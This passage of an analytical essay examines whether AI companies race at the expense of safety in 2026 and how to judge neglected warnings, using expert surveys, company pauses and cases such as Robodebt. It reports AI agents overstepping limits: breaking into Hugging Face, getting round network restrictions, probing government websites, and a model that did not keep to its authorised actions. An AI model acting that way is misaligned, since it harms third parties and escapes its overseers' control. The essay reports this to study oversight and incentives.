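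Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10 per cent, but competition was not one of them, so they seem to think it is partly fixable. These opinions can't show that companies behave as the model predicts.

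### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy is the best evidence for the model. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in the model follows almost the same rule. A reasonable defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it, but the same reasoning leads everyone in a race to take fewer precautions.

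OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of dangerous hacking ability. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, and two days later it began releasing the model (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had looked for the risk and disclosed it, and the released version refuses advanced hacking requests. Whether this was neglect depends on how well those restrictions work.

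Some evidence also counts against the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links that pause to an agent getting round a network restriction, while the Associated Press links it to agents probing government websites. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

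These pauses slowed the companies in a race, but they came after something had gone wrong, so they show that a company will react to an incident without showing that it would act on a warning beforehand.

A stronger counterexample came later in September, when OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already begun, so outside pressure may have contributed to the decision.

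Some AI company leaders asked for a way to stop racing one another. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

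The model explains why a company might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. A call for a slowdown can also serve the interests of a company near the front, which would benefit if everyone else held their positions.

So far the agreements are weak. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September has no legal force either. In November California instead sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models.

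### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

After an accident, an investigator knows which warning mattered, but the manager who received it may have had hundreds of others. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time among just over 4,000 of the shuttle's most critical components. Each waiver let the shuttle fly with a potential problem unresolved.

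Ignoring most warnings can be reasonable. Suppose an organisation receives 500 a year, and acting on each would cost $20,000. Only five are real, and each of those will do $1 million of harm if ignored. Acting on all 500 costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of harm. But if checking whether a warning is real costs $500, the organisation can check them all and fix the five real problems for $350,000. It is then at fault for failing to check, even though it had good reason not to act on every warning.

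This objection is stronger against some cases than others. The eating disorders charity had one complaint about snacks in October 2022, which would have been easy to dismiss. Boeing had one slow response from one test pilot, but more simulator runs would have cost little compared with redesigning an aircraft.

Robodebt is the strongest example here of an organisation neglecting a known risk. The legal advice was specific and in writing before the scheme began, and the government could have asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion in 2015 instead of 2019. It is also hard to see why an official would intentionally mislead colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal if the problem had seemed trivial at the time.

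### What a comparison with successes would need

Inquiries also study failures almost exclusively. Even if every warning in the record was clear at the time, organisations whose systems hurt nobody may have ignored just as many.

Inquiries that cover only failures can't show whether ignoring warnings predicts harm, because that also depends on how often organisations ignored warnings and no harm followed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, 50 seriously injure people, and inquiries find that 40 of those 50 organisations had ignored a clear warning. If 760 of the other 950 had ignored one too, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, and ignoring warnings doesn't predict harm. If only 95 of the 950 had, then harm followed in 30 per cent of the deployments with an ignored warning (40 of 135) and about 1 per cent of the rest (10 of 865).

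Studying only successes has the opposite problem. Some researchers have looked for the habits of "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues object that the researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. In their view, a fair comparison needs accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

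For automated decisions, researchers could start with every American state that uses software to detect unemployment fraud. They would record each warning and the agency's response at the time, before anyone knew the outcome. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of decisions in every state, including those with no scandal, since a state may appear safe only because nobody has looked.

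AI companies' safety frameworks could make a similar study possible, because some frameworks set danger thresholds before the company knows how a model will perform. Researchers could list every model that reached a threshold and what the company did next, whether or not an incident followed. The list would have to include models that companies held back, and outsiders usually learn about those only if the company discloses them or someone tells a reporter.
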